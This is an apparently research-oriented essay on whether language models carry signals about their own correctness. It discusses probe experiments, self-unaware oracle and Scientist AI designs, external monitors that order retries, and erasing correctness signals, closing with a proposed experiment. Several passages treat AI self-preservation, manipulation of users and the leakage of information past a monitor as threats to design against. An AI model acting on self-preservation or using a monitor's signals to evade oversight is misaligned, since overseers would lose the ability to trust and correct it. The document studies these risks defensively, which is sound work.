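The researchers had four open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe scored the model's activations from 0 to 100 for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. The model saw the score and had to try to raise it without knowing what it measured. In some sessions the researchers rewarded the opposite quality, and in others they gave random scores. Someone reading the conversation couldn't tell which quality the researchers were rewarding.

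In the sentiment sessions, middle-layer activations became more positive under all three kinds of scoring, including random scores, so a rise under normal scoring is not enough to show control. The researchers compared the final turn when they had rewarded a quality with the final turn when they had rewarded its opposite. They made 120 such comparisons across models, layers, types of score and outcome measures. The difference was statistically significant and in the right direction in 45 of them, but every effect was small, at less than half a standard deviation where they measured activations.

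That is more than chance would produce, so the scores did have some effect. But 24 of the 45 came from the sentiment tests and only 8 from the tests of truth. Sentiment may be a special case because a rising score is good news. If the activations drift towards positive sentiment, the scores rise under one rule and fall under the opposite rule. Seeing those scores could then make the activations more or less positive, without the model finding or controlling anything. The results also don't show whether the model can predict its behavior, since a system may be able to read a state that it can't change.

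### Do choices and reports share a cause?

Atkinson and colleagues looked for evidence that a model's report about a choice comes from the same internal process as the choice. Their experiments, reported in October 2026, used preferences they had created themselves, so they had a known answer to compare with the model's reports.

Researchers trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other features. Five randomly drawn weights, one per feature, determined each character's choices. The models saw the choices during training but never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked a model how heavily it had weighted each feature, then compared its answer with the weights that best explained the model's choices.

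The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose as intended before it could accurately describe its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

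Over the same period, the information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers suggest that the layers that put things into words can use this information only if it is available early enough. To test this, they used a 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't describe its preferences when they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced noticeably better reports.

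They then tried to distinguish models that reported accurately from those that didn't, without checking the reports. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons (adapters) on the two versions of the large model, each for one new character. Every adapter made good choices, but only those on the later version reported accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much its components contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same components contributed to both in the same proportions.

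The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The researchers also kept only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect. This supports the idea that their choices and reports use some of the same information.

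The method separates the groups on average, but their scores overlap too much to classify individual adapters reliably. All the accurate reporters in this comparison used the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones used the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions could have contributed to the gap.

The reports may describe the characters rather than the model itself. If training stored the information that Gregor Samsa likes quiet washing machines, the model could use it both to choose for him and to describe his tastes, without representing anything about itself. The experiment also didn't compare the model's reports with those of a second model trained on the same choices. The second model might have reported the weights just as accurately, since the researchers could recover a character's weights from a small number of choices.

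## If self-assessment is moved to a separate module, is the solver ignorant of itself?

Some researchers would prefer a powerful problem-solver to have no knowledge of itself. A system that doesn't know it exists can't plan to protect itself, and has no reason to manipulate the people who read its answers. In this design, a separate monitor decides which answers to trust. Whether the solver stays ignorant of itself depends on what its activations already contain and on what the monitor sends back to it.

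### Where the proposal comes from

Steven Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) proposed an oracle, a system that only answers questions, with no concept of "me" in its model of the world. The system might learn from the news that an AI project is running on a supercomputer in Mexico, and even predict what that AI will do, without concluding that it is that AI. People could ask it for the least improbable scenario in which someone cures cancer within ten years, then test the treatment themselves. Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't know it is a calculation on a physical machine could not engage in deception or self-preservation.

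Commenters on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* doubted that anyone could build such an oracle. One of Byrnes's examples was an algorithm resembling the human neocortex, and a critic replied that this sounds like humans, who are self-aware. The critic agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe, but saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. Byrnes conceded that his definitions needed work. In August 2019, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary", and he later added that he was no longer excited about the broader approach.

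In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" with a related aim. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. The system has no built-in awareness of its situation, no lasting goals and no memory between questions. They warn that a hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording of a question. To guard against this, they suggest not mentioning the AI in questions, or asking about an imagined world in which its answers have no effect.

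Scientist AI, however, is meant to learn how far to trust its own outputs, so that a safety check can be stricter when its estimates are uncertain. The self-ignorant solver design goes further by moving that judgment to another module.

The idea of such a module comes from research on metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. *Metareasoning*, an introduction to the field, describes a controller that decides when a system has reasoned enough to act. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave such controllers a rule based on the value of computation: keep reasoning if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time it takes. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) turns this trade-off into a reward for training the language model itself. The solver then learns to judge how much reasoning a problem warrants, which is the opposite of the self-ignorant design.

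### When should the monitor order a retry?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, submitting it is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.6, submitting has an expected value of 0.2, which is better than abstaining. A second attempt would raise the chance of success to 0.7 but carry a penalty of 0.1, giving an expected value of 2 × 0.7 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.3. The monitor therefore triggers a second attempt.

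With these payoffs, retrying is better than submitting the first answer only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. If the chance after a retry were actually 0.64, the retry would be worth 0.18 and the monitor should have submitted the first answer. The monitor therefore needs well-calibrated estimates of the chance of success for both the first answer and a retry. Most correctness probes estimate only the chance that an answer is right. To estimate the benefit of a retry, the monitor would need a record of how the solver's second attempts turn out.

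### What each kind of monitor needs

A monitor that receives only the question and the solver's past results can act before the solver starts, for example by sending an unpromising question to another model or a person instead. It needs information about which kinds of question the solver gets wrong, but not access to the solver's internals. Because it gives every attempt at a question the same score, it can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

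A monitor that reads the solver's answers can judge each attempt, and may need little information about the solver if it has enough knowledge of the subject. One such monitor is the general predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models' records. Its stated probabilities were off by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average for answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, while yes-or-no estimates without that training were off by 20 to 22. With errors limited to 5 percent, it allowed 30 percent more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama 3 70B's own confidence did. On a new question set, it needed graded answers to about 5 percent of the questions to restore its calibration.

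A monitor that reads activations needs the most access to the solver. Developers have to save the solver's activations, grade a sample of its answers and train a probe, and they would probably have to repeat this whenever they change the solver. The monitor could then use private signal, and Ashuach and colleagues suggest it could catch errors that tools without access to activations miss. The benefit may be small, since their self-probes had only a slight advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics.

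| What the monitor sees | What it must know about the solver | What a retry order may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Question and past results | Which kinds of question it gets wrong | This question is of a difficult kind |
| Written answer | Little, if the monitor knows the subject | This attempt looks faulty, and perhaps where |
| Activations | Its internals, plus a sample of marked answers | Signs of failure that may not appear in the text |

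The last row creates a problem for the design. A solver may contain a sign of likely failure that none of its later layers use. If a monitor detects that sign and responds with "try again", it puts the information in the solver's prompt, where it can easily affect the next answer.

### What an order tells the solver

Only the user needs to see the monitor's decision to accept an answer or abstain. A retry order goes to the solver and implies that the monitor rated the first attempt as doubtful. A language model can probably infer this even without being told the monitor's rule, because in ordinary writing "try again" usually follows a mistake.

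How much an order to retry reveals depends on which problems the monitor gives it for. Suppose half the problems are easy for the solver and half are hard. A retry raises its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.92 on an easy problem and from 0.6 to 0.7 on a hard one. Under the same scoring as before, retrying a hard problem gains 0.1 points and retrying an easy one loses 0.06. The monitor could make the order less revealing by also giving it for some easy problems.

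| Problems retried | Chance that the first attempt was right, given a retry order | Net gain per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hard ones only | 0.60 | 5.0 points |
| Hard ones and half the easy ones | 0.70 | 3.5 points |
| All | 0.75 | 2.0 points |

A solver that knew the policy but couldn't otherwise tell easy problems from hard ones would start by estimating its chance of success at the average, 0.75. Under the first policy, an order to retry would lower that estimate to 0.60, while knowing that no retry was coming could raise it to 0.9. Retrying every problem would give the solver no information about its chances, but would lose three of the five points that retries could have gained.

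A less wasteful option is to send the original question to a fresh copy of the solver without mentioning the first attempt. If the solver has no memory, its input is the same for a retry as for a new question. It would have to choose its words with some randomness, or it would give the same answer again. But a fresh attempt is no more likely to be right than the first one, so any improvement has to come from the monitor choosing between them.

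If two independent attempts each have a 60 percent chance of success, both are right 36 percent of the time and exactly one is right 48 percent of the time. To reach 70 percent accuracy overall, the monitor would have to pick the right attempt in about 71 percent of the cases where only one is right. Kirin's probe did slightly better, though only on a small set of artificial logic questions. Secret retries may therefore be feasible, but not with a monitor that sees only the question.

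They also don't tell the solver what went wrong, but this may not matter much, because Gemma 2 2B made little use of the warnings that Sun and colleagues gave it.

A solver can learn more about itself from feedback if it remembers the feedback. Some of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested turned down more coding contracts after seeing their own failures. Bengio and colleagues want to keep Scientist AI from becoming an agent, and they note that feeding its outputs and new observations into its next question would make it one. A retry prompt that includes the first attempt and the monitor's doubts is a small step toward that.

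Information can also reach the solver in less obvious ways. Developers might reward answers that the monitor accepted, or include the monitor's logs in later training data. Byrnes gives the example of a race condition, a software bug that makes the result depend on the timing of operations. Such a bug could leak facts about the physical machine into the system's model of the world. One commenter who had worked with advertising data doubted that anyone could remove every clue, because their company had anonymized its customer records to the legal standard and could still narrow any record down to about three people.

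### The argument from the probing experiments

Even if the monitor never sends anything back, the solver may not be ignorant. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Solvers that nobody has asked to assess themselves still carry a correctness signal.
2. If a linear probe can read a signal, the model's later layers could use it, or could learn to with further training.
3. Therefore, moving the monitor outside the solver does not make the solver ignorant of itself.

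The experiments support the first premise if "asked" refers only to the prompt, since probes predict success on ordinary questions that don't mention confidence. The premise is less secure if "asked" also covers training. Ashuach and colleagues' three main models were instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests), and Xiao and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models except where they noted otherwise. Instruction tuning can include training in when to decline, which Kazei suspects strengthened the signal in a small Llama model.

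There is less evidence from base models, which have learned only to continue text. Kadavath and colleagues mostly used base models, but their P(IK) training changed the whole model, so it can't show whether the models already encoded predictions of their own correctness. Ferrando and colleagues provide better evidence because they found their directions for known and unknown names in a base version of Gemma, though these directions track familiarity rather than correctness.

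There is also a theoretical reason to expect a correctness signal in base models. Training penalizes confident wrong guesses about the next word, so a model achieves lower loss if it detects that it has failed to retrieve a fact and spreads its probabilities more widely. It can do this without being asked to assess itself. But the training text also contains many examples of people saying they don't know something, and a base model may have learned the signal from those. A cleaner test would train a solver without such text and then probe it, which these studies did not do.

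The second premise is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible. Each unit in a later MLP starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear probe does, so a single unit could compute the probe's score.

Depth limits this somewhat. The best layer for trivia in Llama 3.3 70B was layer 76 of 80. A signal that first appeared there could reach only the last four layers, unless it influenced a word that the model wrote and then read back. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer was near the middle, so a signal that first appeared there could reach many more layers.

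A modest amount of further training can also connect an internal signal to behavior. Cheang and colleagues, for example, trained Llama 3 8B to decline most questions on which it would have guessed.

But a model may not use a signal that is available to it. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, the information about correctness didn't help Kumaran and colleagues predict when the model would decline. Developers might leave a correctness signal unused by never training the solver to act on it, or they might encourage its use by accident. If they reward right answers and penalize long ones, the solver benefits from judging which problems need more work, much as it would under the reward in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*.

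A stronger objection is that most of the signal is public. If a probe predicts failures by detecting history questions, the solver's activations need only contain the topic. The probe learned from the solver's record that the solver is bad at history, and stores that fact in its own weights. So a probe can be accurate even if the solver has no information about its weakness. The first premise supports the conclusion only where the signal is private, and the evidence for private signal so far is a small advantage on factual questions.

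### Four kinds of ignorance

A solver can be ignorant of itself in one of the four senses set out earlier but not in another, so the argument's conclusion may hold for only some of them.

- **Decodable.** The solver isn't ignorant if a probe can extract information about its success that the question and its past results don't provide. Small private signals of this kind seem to exist for factual recall.
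- **Used.** This varies between models and signals. A solver that must always answer can't use its confidence to decline, but could still use it to decide how long to reason or whether to check a step.
- **Reportable.** Current models often forecast their success poorly, and this design never asks for a forecast. A solver could be close to ignorant in this sense while a probe predicts its errors well.
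- **Self-attributed.** The correctness probes provide no evidence about this. A sign that retrieval has failed can change the next word without the model connecting it to a particular AI system.

Byrnes's definition concerns the last sense. His oracle could represent a question as hard, or an AI in Mexico as unreliable, as long as it didn't identify that AI as itself. So correctness signals don't show that a self-unaware oracle is impossible.

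The evidence casts doubt on one way of guaranteeing that a system is unaware of itself. Byrnes suggested labeling some variables as part of the model of the world and others as self-knowledge, then preventing the two from mixing. But a language model's activations mix facts about the question with traces of the model's own processing. Developers would first have to find out which parts carry which kind of information, and the two may overlap.

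### A solver that only does mathematics

The evidence for private signal comes from factual questions, so a solver limited to mathematics might be closer to ignorant of itself. If its activations held no private signal, an outside model that read only the problem could replace the monitor for predictions made before the solver starts.

A mathematics solver would also have less need for a model of the world. In the comments on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes points out that a chess program plans its moves but can't plan to keep itself switched on, because it has no information about computers, electricity or the people who run it. Similarly, a solver whose training text never mentioned AI systems would have little from which to form a concept of itself. Bengio and colleagues see narrow training as a way to limit an AI's capacity to act as an agent, but don't expect it to remove the risk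 entirely.

But specializing in mathematics doesn't remove the correctness signal. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, still predicted the model's success better than the words of the problem alone did. The study didn't compare this probe with one on another model's activations, so some or all of the difference could come from information about the problem that other models could also pick up but a word count misses.

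A private signal could also appear after the solver starts working on a problem. Sun and colleagues' probes could often predict Gemma 2 2B's addition errors just before it made them, though another model's activations might have predicted them equally well. The models that Ashuach and colleagues compared on mathematics questions were general-purpose, so they had learned about AI systems and much else from their training text.

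Model size also limits the conclusion. Three of the four models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Ashuach and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. Only the fourth, Qwen3 32B, had activations that beat the best peer's on GSM1K disagreements at the best layer, and its lead of 0.015 wasn't statistically significant. A larger model may represent the public features of a problem so well that its private signal adds even less, or it may have better access to its own states, as Lindsey's concept injection tests suggest. A missing signal in small models is therefore weak evidence that a frontier mathematics solver would lack one.

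### Does the design need an ignorant solver?

A system that is ignorant of itself may still be unsafe. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* points out that evolution produces organisms that protect themselves, though evolution has no awareness of itself. If developers keep the AI projects whose answers happen to favor keeping them running and shut down the rest, the surviving systems will tend to give such answers, even if none has a concept of itself. A monitor could add to this selection effect if developers choose between solvers by how often it accepts their answers.

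A more recent version of Scientist AI does not depend on the system being ignorant of itself. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow their system to forecast the effects of its own answers. They want it to be "disinterested", meaning that its training gives it no stake in which effects occur. Developers may not reward the system, or choose between versions of it, based on what its answers cause. They may add observed effects to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. These rules address the commenter's objection by forbidding the selection that could produce self-protecting systems.

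The 2026 design still has a separate module, code outside the predictor called the scaffold, which decides whether to release an answer. It has the predictor estimate how likely harm would be if the answer were released and if it were withheld, and withholds the answer when the difference exceeds a threshold. Because the predictor evaluates its own outputs, it would not count as a solver ignorant of itself.

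Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is useful only if dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the data equally well and training doesn't favor them by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue for both assumptions but don't test them on a trained system. They also concede that a predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words. Probes on current models have found information of roughly this kind, such as the length of a coming reply. A disinterested predictor could contain such information without being dangerous, but inspectors who read only its written explanations would miss it.

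## Can information about itself be removed from the solver?

A developer could try to delete the signal in the solver's activations that predicts whether its answer is correct. Researchers call this concept erasure and have mostly used it to stop classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender. Correctness is harder to erase because the signal may overlap with information the solver needs.

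### Deleting a direction

A linear probe measures how far an activation h lies along some direction w. If w has length 1, this formula deletes everything that the probe measures:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Deleting a probe's direction makes that probe give every activation the same score, but a new probe may find the same property along another direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore train a linear probe, delete its direction, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no new probe does better than guessing. On vectors for words with male or female associations, 35 rounds of this "iterative nullspace projection" cut a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart from 100 to 49.3 percent. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later removed such information about as well with one well-chosen deletion, which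 also disturbed the remaining information less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one deletion can be enough to stop linear probes from predicting correctness. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. Here the classes are right and wrong answers, and the constant guess is the single probability that works best across all questions.

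The theorem applies to convex losses, such as the logarithmic loss that Kadavath and colleagues used to train P(IK). With a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss on its average prediction for that class. For a linear probe, the average prediction is the same as the prediction for the average activation. If both classes have the same average activation, the probe can't do better than always giving that one prediction. If the averages differ, a probe with a small weight in the direction of the difference will do better than a constant prediction.

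Removing the information a linear probe uses can leave information that a nonlinear probe can read. Suppose each activation has two numbers, which average (2, 0) for right answers and (0, 0) for wrong ones. Deleting the first number makes both averages (0, 0), so a linear probe has nothing left to use. But if the second number is 3 or −3 with equal chances for right answers, and 1 or −1 with equal chances for wrong ones, a nonlinear probe can square it and get 9 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one.

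He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score. For example, if three right answers score 1, 1 and −2 and every wrong answer scores 0, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.67. A probe trained to the lowest possible loss on the data used for the erasure would still output a constant. The averages may differ again on new questions.

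### Watching what the model does afterwards

Erasure can also show whether a model uses a property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) deleted grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT still predicted words. Deleting broad word classes, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94 to 62 percent, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90 percent. Deleting information about where phrases begin had almost no effect, although a probe could identify those places with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing.

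The choice of eraser affects the result. The method in *LEACE* equalizes the average activations of the classes while changing the activations as little as possible. Using it to delete word-class information at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while a cruder eraser raised it to 3.24. Much of the cruder eraser's damage therefore came from the method itself rather than the loss of word-class information. Researchers studying correctness signals could similarly conclude that a solver needs its signal when a crude eraser has damaged something else.

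### A different signal for each kind of question

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted a correctness signal from five models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models read right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After the deletion, linear probes separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance (AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.51). This shows that linear erasure works, but the researchers supplied the answers and didn't report whether the deletion made the models' own answers worse.

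The result also covers only one kind of question. Cho and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions on TruthfulQA and HaluEval, a set of hallucination examples, with a cosine of 0.08 between them. Deleting one would shorten the other by only about 0.3 percent, so a signal erased on one set very likely survives on another, though they didn't test this.

An eraser trained on many kinds of question might do better. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. When the researchers trained probes on several datasets and tested them on a held-out one, the averages rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. The datasets therefore seem to share some of the signal, and an eraser trained on several of them could target that shared part.

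Pooling questions creates another problem, because a solver's success is related to the subject of the question. Suppose 70 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones are about geography, and the rest are about history. Let a be the average activation for geography questions and b the average for history questions, whether the answers are right or wrong. The averages for right and wrong answers then differ by

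(0.7a + 0.3b) − (0.3a + 0.7b) = 0.4(a − b)

To make this difference zero, an eraser has to make a equal to b, and then no linear probe can tell geography from history. The eraser could avoid this by letting right and wrong answers differ within each subject so that the differences cancel out overall, but then a probe trained on one subject could still predict success. He and colleagues prove that this dilemma arises whenever two such labels are associated.

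A solver needs information about a question's subject, but that information also helps predict whether it will answer correctly. Equalizing the average representations for right and wrong answers within each subject is therefore better than erasing everything that predicts success. He et al. built an eraser of this kind and tested it on chest X-rays, where they wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube but keep signs of a collapsed lung. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost to ordinary erasure and hid the tube about as well among patients with the same diagnosis. The method has not been tested on correctness signals. It would keep the public signal about the subject and delete only what predicts success within a subject, including any private signal.

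### What a linear eraser leaves behind

The effect in the squared-number example also occurs with real data. After Ravfogel and colleagues had edited word vectors so that a linear classifier could only guess gender, a small neural network still recovered it from those vectors with 85 percent accuracy.

Correctness may be simpler than gender in this respect. Cho and colleagues found that several nonlinear classifiers were within 0.02 AUROC of a linear probe, and *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which steers models towards correct answers, reports that extracting the signal takes only modest nonlinearity. However, these comparisons used intact activations, where a linear and a nonlinear probe can do equally well by using separate copies of the same information. A linear classifier already identified gender perfectly from the original word vectors, so no nonlinear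 classifier could have beaten it, yet a nonlinear copy of the information remained after the erasure. It is not yet known whether correctness has such a copy.

Nonlinear erasers exist too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from short biographies and then tried to recover it with three kinds of nonlinear probe. The probes were 54 to 57 percent accurate, compared with 53.7 percent for always guessing the more common gender. Probes could still identify the person's profession about three times in four. Nonlinear probes can therefore fail to recover erased information, but no test can try every possible probe. *LEACE* conjectures that a general defense against nonlinear probes is impossible without damaging the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

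A solver's later layers are nonlinear as well. Passing a linear test therefore doesn't mean that the solver can no longer use the signal.

### Erasing recall along with the signal

If the private signal reflects successful recall, as the evidence on factual questions suggests, removing it may impair recall. Suppose a model's activations represent Hungerford's country strongly when it has retrieved the fact and weakly when it hasn't. A probe could use that strength to predict whether the model will answer correctly, but removing the differences in strength from the activations might also remove part of the answer.

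The closest test is Liu (2026), *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Liu had Llama 3.1 8B answer medical exam questions and looked at the ones it usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. Deleting the direction that separated these errors from correct answers reduced accuracy on 1,273 questions by 3.6 percentage points. The deletion corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct answers wrong. Ten deletions of random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average.

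Liu offers two explanations for the damage. The error signal may share a direction with other information that the model needs, or the direction may itself be necessary for correct reasoning. A more careful deletion might avoid the damage under the first explanation but not under the second. A variant that adjusted for correlations between the numbers in the activations caused a drop of 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence for the first explanation, because the results of the two versions are too close to tell apart. Liu calls the method LEACE in the abstract but says in a footnote that neither version was the full LEACE procedure.

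The signal that Liu deleted came from activations at the end of the answer. At the end of the prompt, a probe for the same errors was 54.4 percent accurate, against 50 percent for guessing. The experiment shows that deleting an error signal can reduce accuracy. It does not show that deleting a forecast of success before the answer would have the same effect. The link to factual recall is also an inference, because these errors occurred on questions that the model could usually answer.

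### Changing the training instead

Developers could also try to stop a solver from learning about itself, for example by withholding text about AI systems. This would mainly affect self-attribution, but might also limit what the solver can report, since it would have fewer descriptions of AI to repeat. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well, which suggests that the descriptions come from general beliefs about AI. Those beliefs probably come largely from text, but it is an inference that removing the text would remove the self-concept.

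The filtering would have to be thorough. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed facts from Persian training text. Cutting only the sentences containing both a fact's subject and its object left a recall score of 30.1 percent. Cutting every sentence that named the subject lowered the score to 24.4 percent, close to the English starting model's 24.1. The equivalent for a solver would be to remove every mention of AI, not just statements about what AI systems can do.

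*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) removes facts more broadly, by replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders before training a model from scratch. But replacing the names of AI products would still leave the model able to learn the idea of a program that answers questions. Even perfect filtering would do little to remove signals that can be decoded from the model or that the model uses, because failing to retrieve a fact about Hungerford leaves the same trace whether or not the model has read about AI.

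The other option is never to train the solver on feedback about its own success. Developers would not train it to state its confidence or to decline questions it would get wrong, and they would keep the monitor's verdicts out of its training data. This could limit how much the solver uses or reports the signal. But if the restriction also ruled out rewards for right answers, developers would lose a common way to train models to reason.

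Removing a solver's information about itself probably wouldn't prevent a decodable signal of whether it will succeed. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in large enough models, a linear signal of whether the model will recall a fact appears very early in next-word prediction training. That training already penalizes wrong guesses, so developers can't withhold all feedback on success from a language model.

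### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive test would erase the solver's information about itself, measure its accuracy, and then train it further. Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA would be a good place to start because its self-probe had the largest lead over probes of other models' activations in the tests by Ashuach and colleagues. The labels should come from Gemma's own answers, and the activations from the end of each question.

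The researchers would fit an eraser within each subject, starting at the first layer and moving up, since a deletion at one layer changes what the later layers receive. They would then train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations and test them on new questions. Gemma's edited activations should predict its success no better than another model's activations do, including on questions where the two models disagree. The target shouldn't be an AUROC of 0.5, because the subject of the question would still predict some successes.

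This needs a large test set, because with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, chance can move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.025 in either direction. That is as large as many of the private signals measured so far. With 4,000 of each, the margin falls to about 0.013.

The next step is to measure accuracy and abstention after the deletion and compare them with the results of deleting random directions. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models that give in when challenged, offers a useful design. It deletes a direction at every layer so that later layers can't restore it, and compares behavior only on questions that the model answers correctly both with and without the deletion. For abstention, the comparison should also include questions that the model gets wrong, since those are the ones it should decline.

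Abstention can have several causes. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for abstention due to ambiguous questions, limits of knowledge, and safety. Erasing the correctness signal should mainly affect abstention due to limits of knowledge. If abstention doesn't change at all, the solver may have been relying on a different signal. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) isolated the part of models' stated confidence not explained by their answer probabilities. That part predicted abstention with an average AUROC of 0.66 but didn't predict correctness.

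If accuracy falls after the erasure, a control from Elazar and colleagues could help explain why. They gave the deleted property back to the model as a separate input and retrained the later layers. Here, that input would be Gemma's measured success rate on each question. If accuracy recovers, the solver needed information about its chances of answering correctly. Otherwise, the eraser probably removed something else, such as part of the recalled fact.

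Finally, the researchers would keep the eraser in place and train two copies of the solver further, one on ordinary text and the other with rewards for answering correctly and for declining when it would be wrong. Copies with random deletions would get the same training for comparison. The signal could return along a new direction, or in a nonlinear form, which *LEACE* leaves as an open question. Refitting the eraser during training would block a new direction but not a nonlinear form.

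| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear probes on Gemma's activations still beat those on another model's | The private signal survived the erasure |
| The signal disappears and accuracy falls more than with random deletions | The eraser removed something the solver needs |
| The signal disappears and accuracy holds | The solver can answer these questions without it |
| The signal returns during training on ordinary text | Learning to predict text is enough to recreate it |
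| The signal returns only with rewards | Withholding feedback could help keep it out |

If ordinary training brings the signal back, developers would have to erase it again whenever they update the solver, and check each time whether erasing it has made the solver less accurate.
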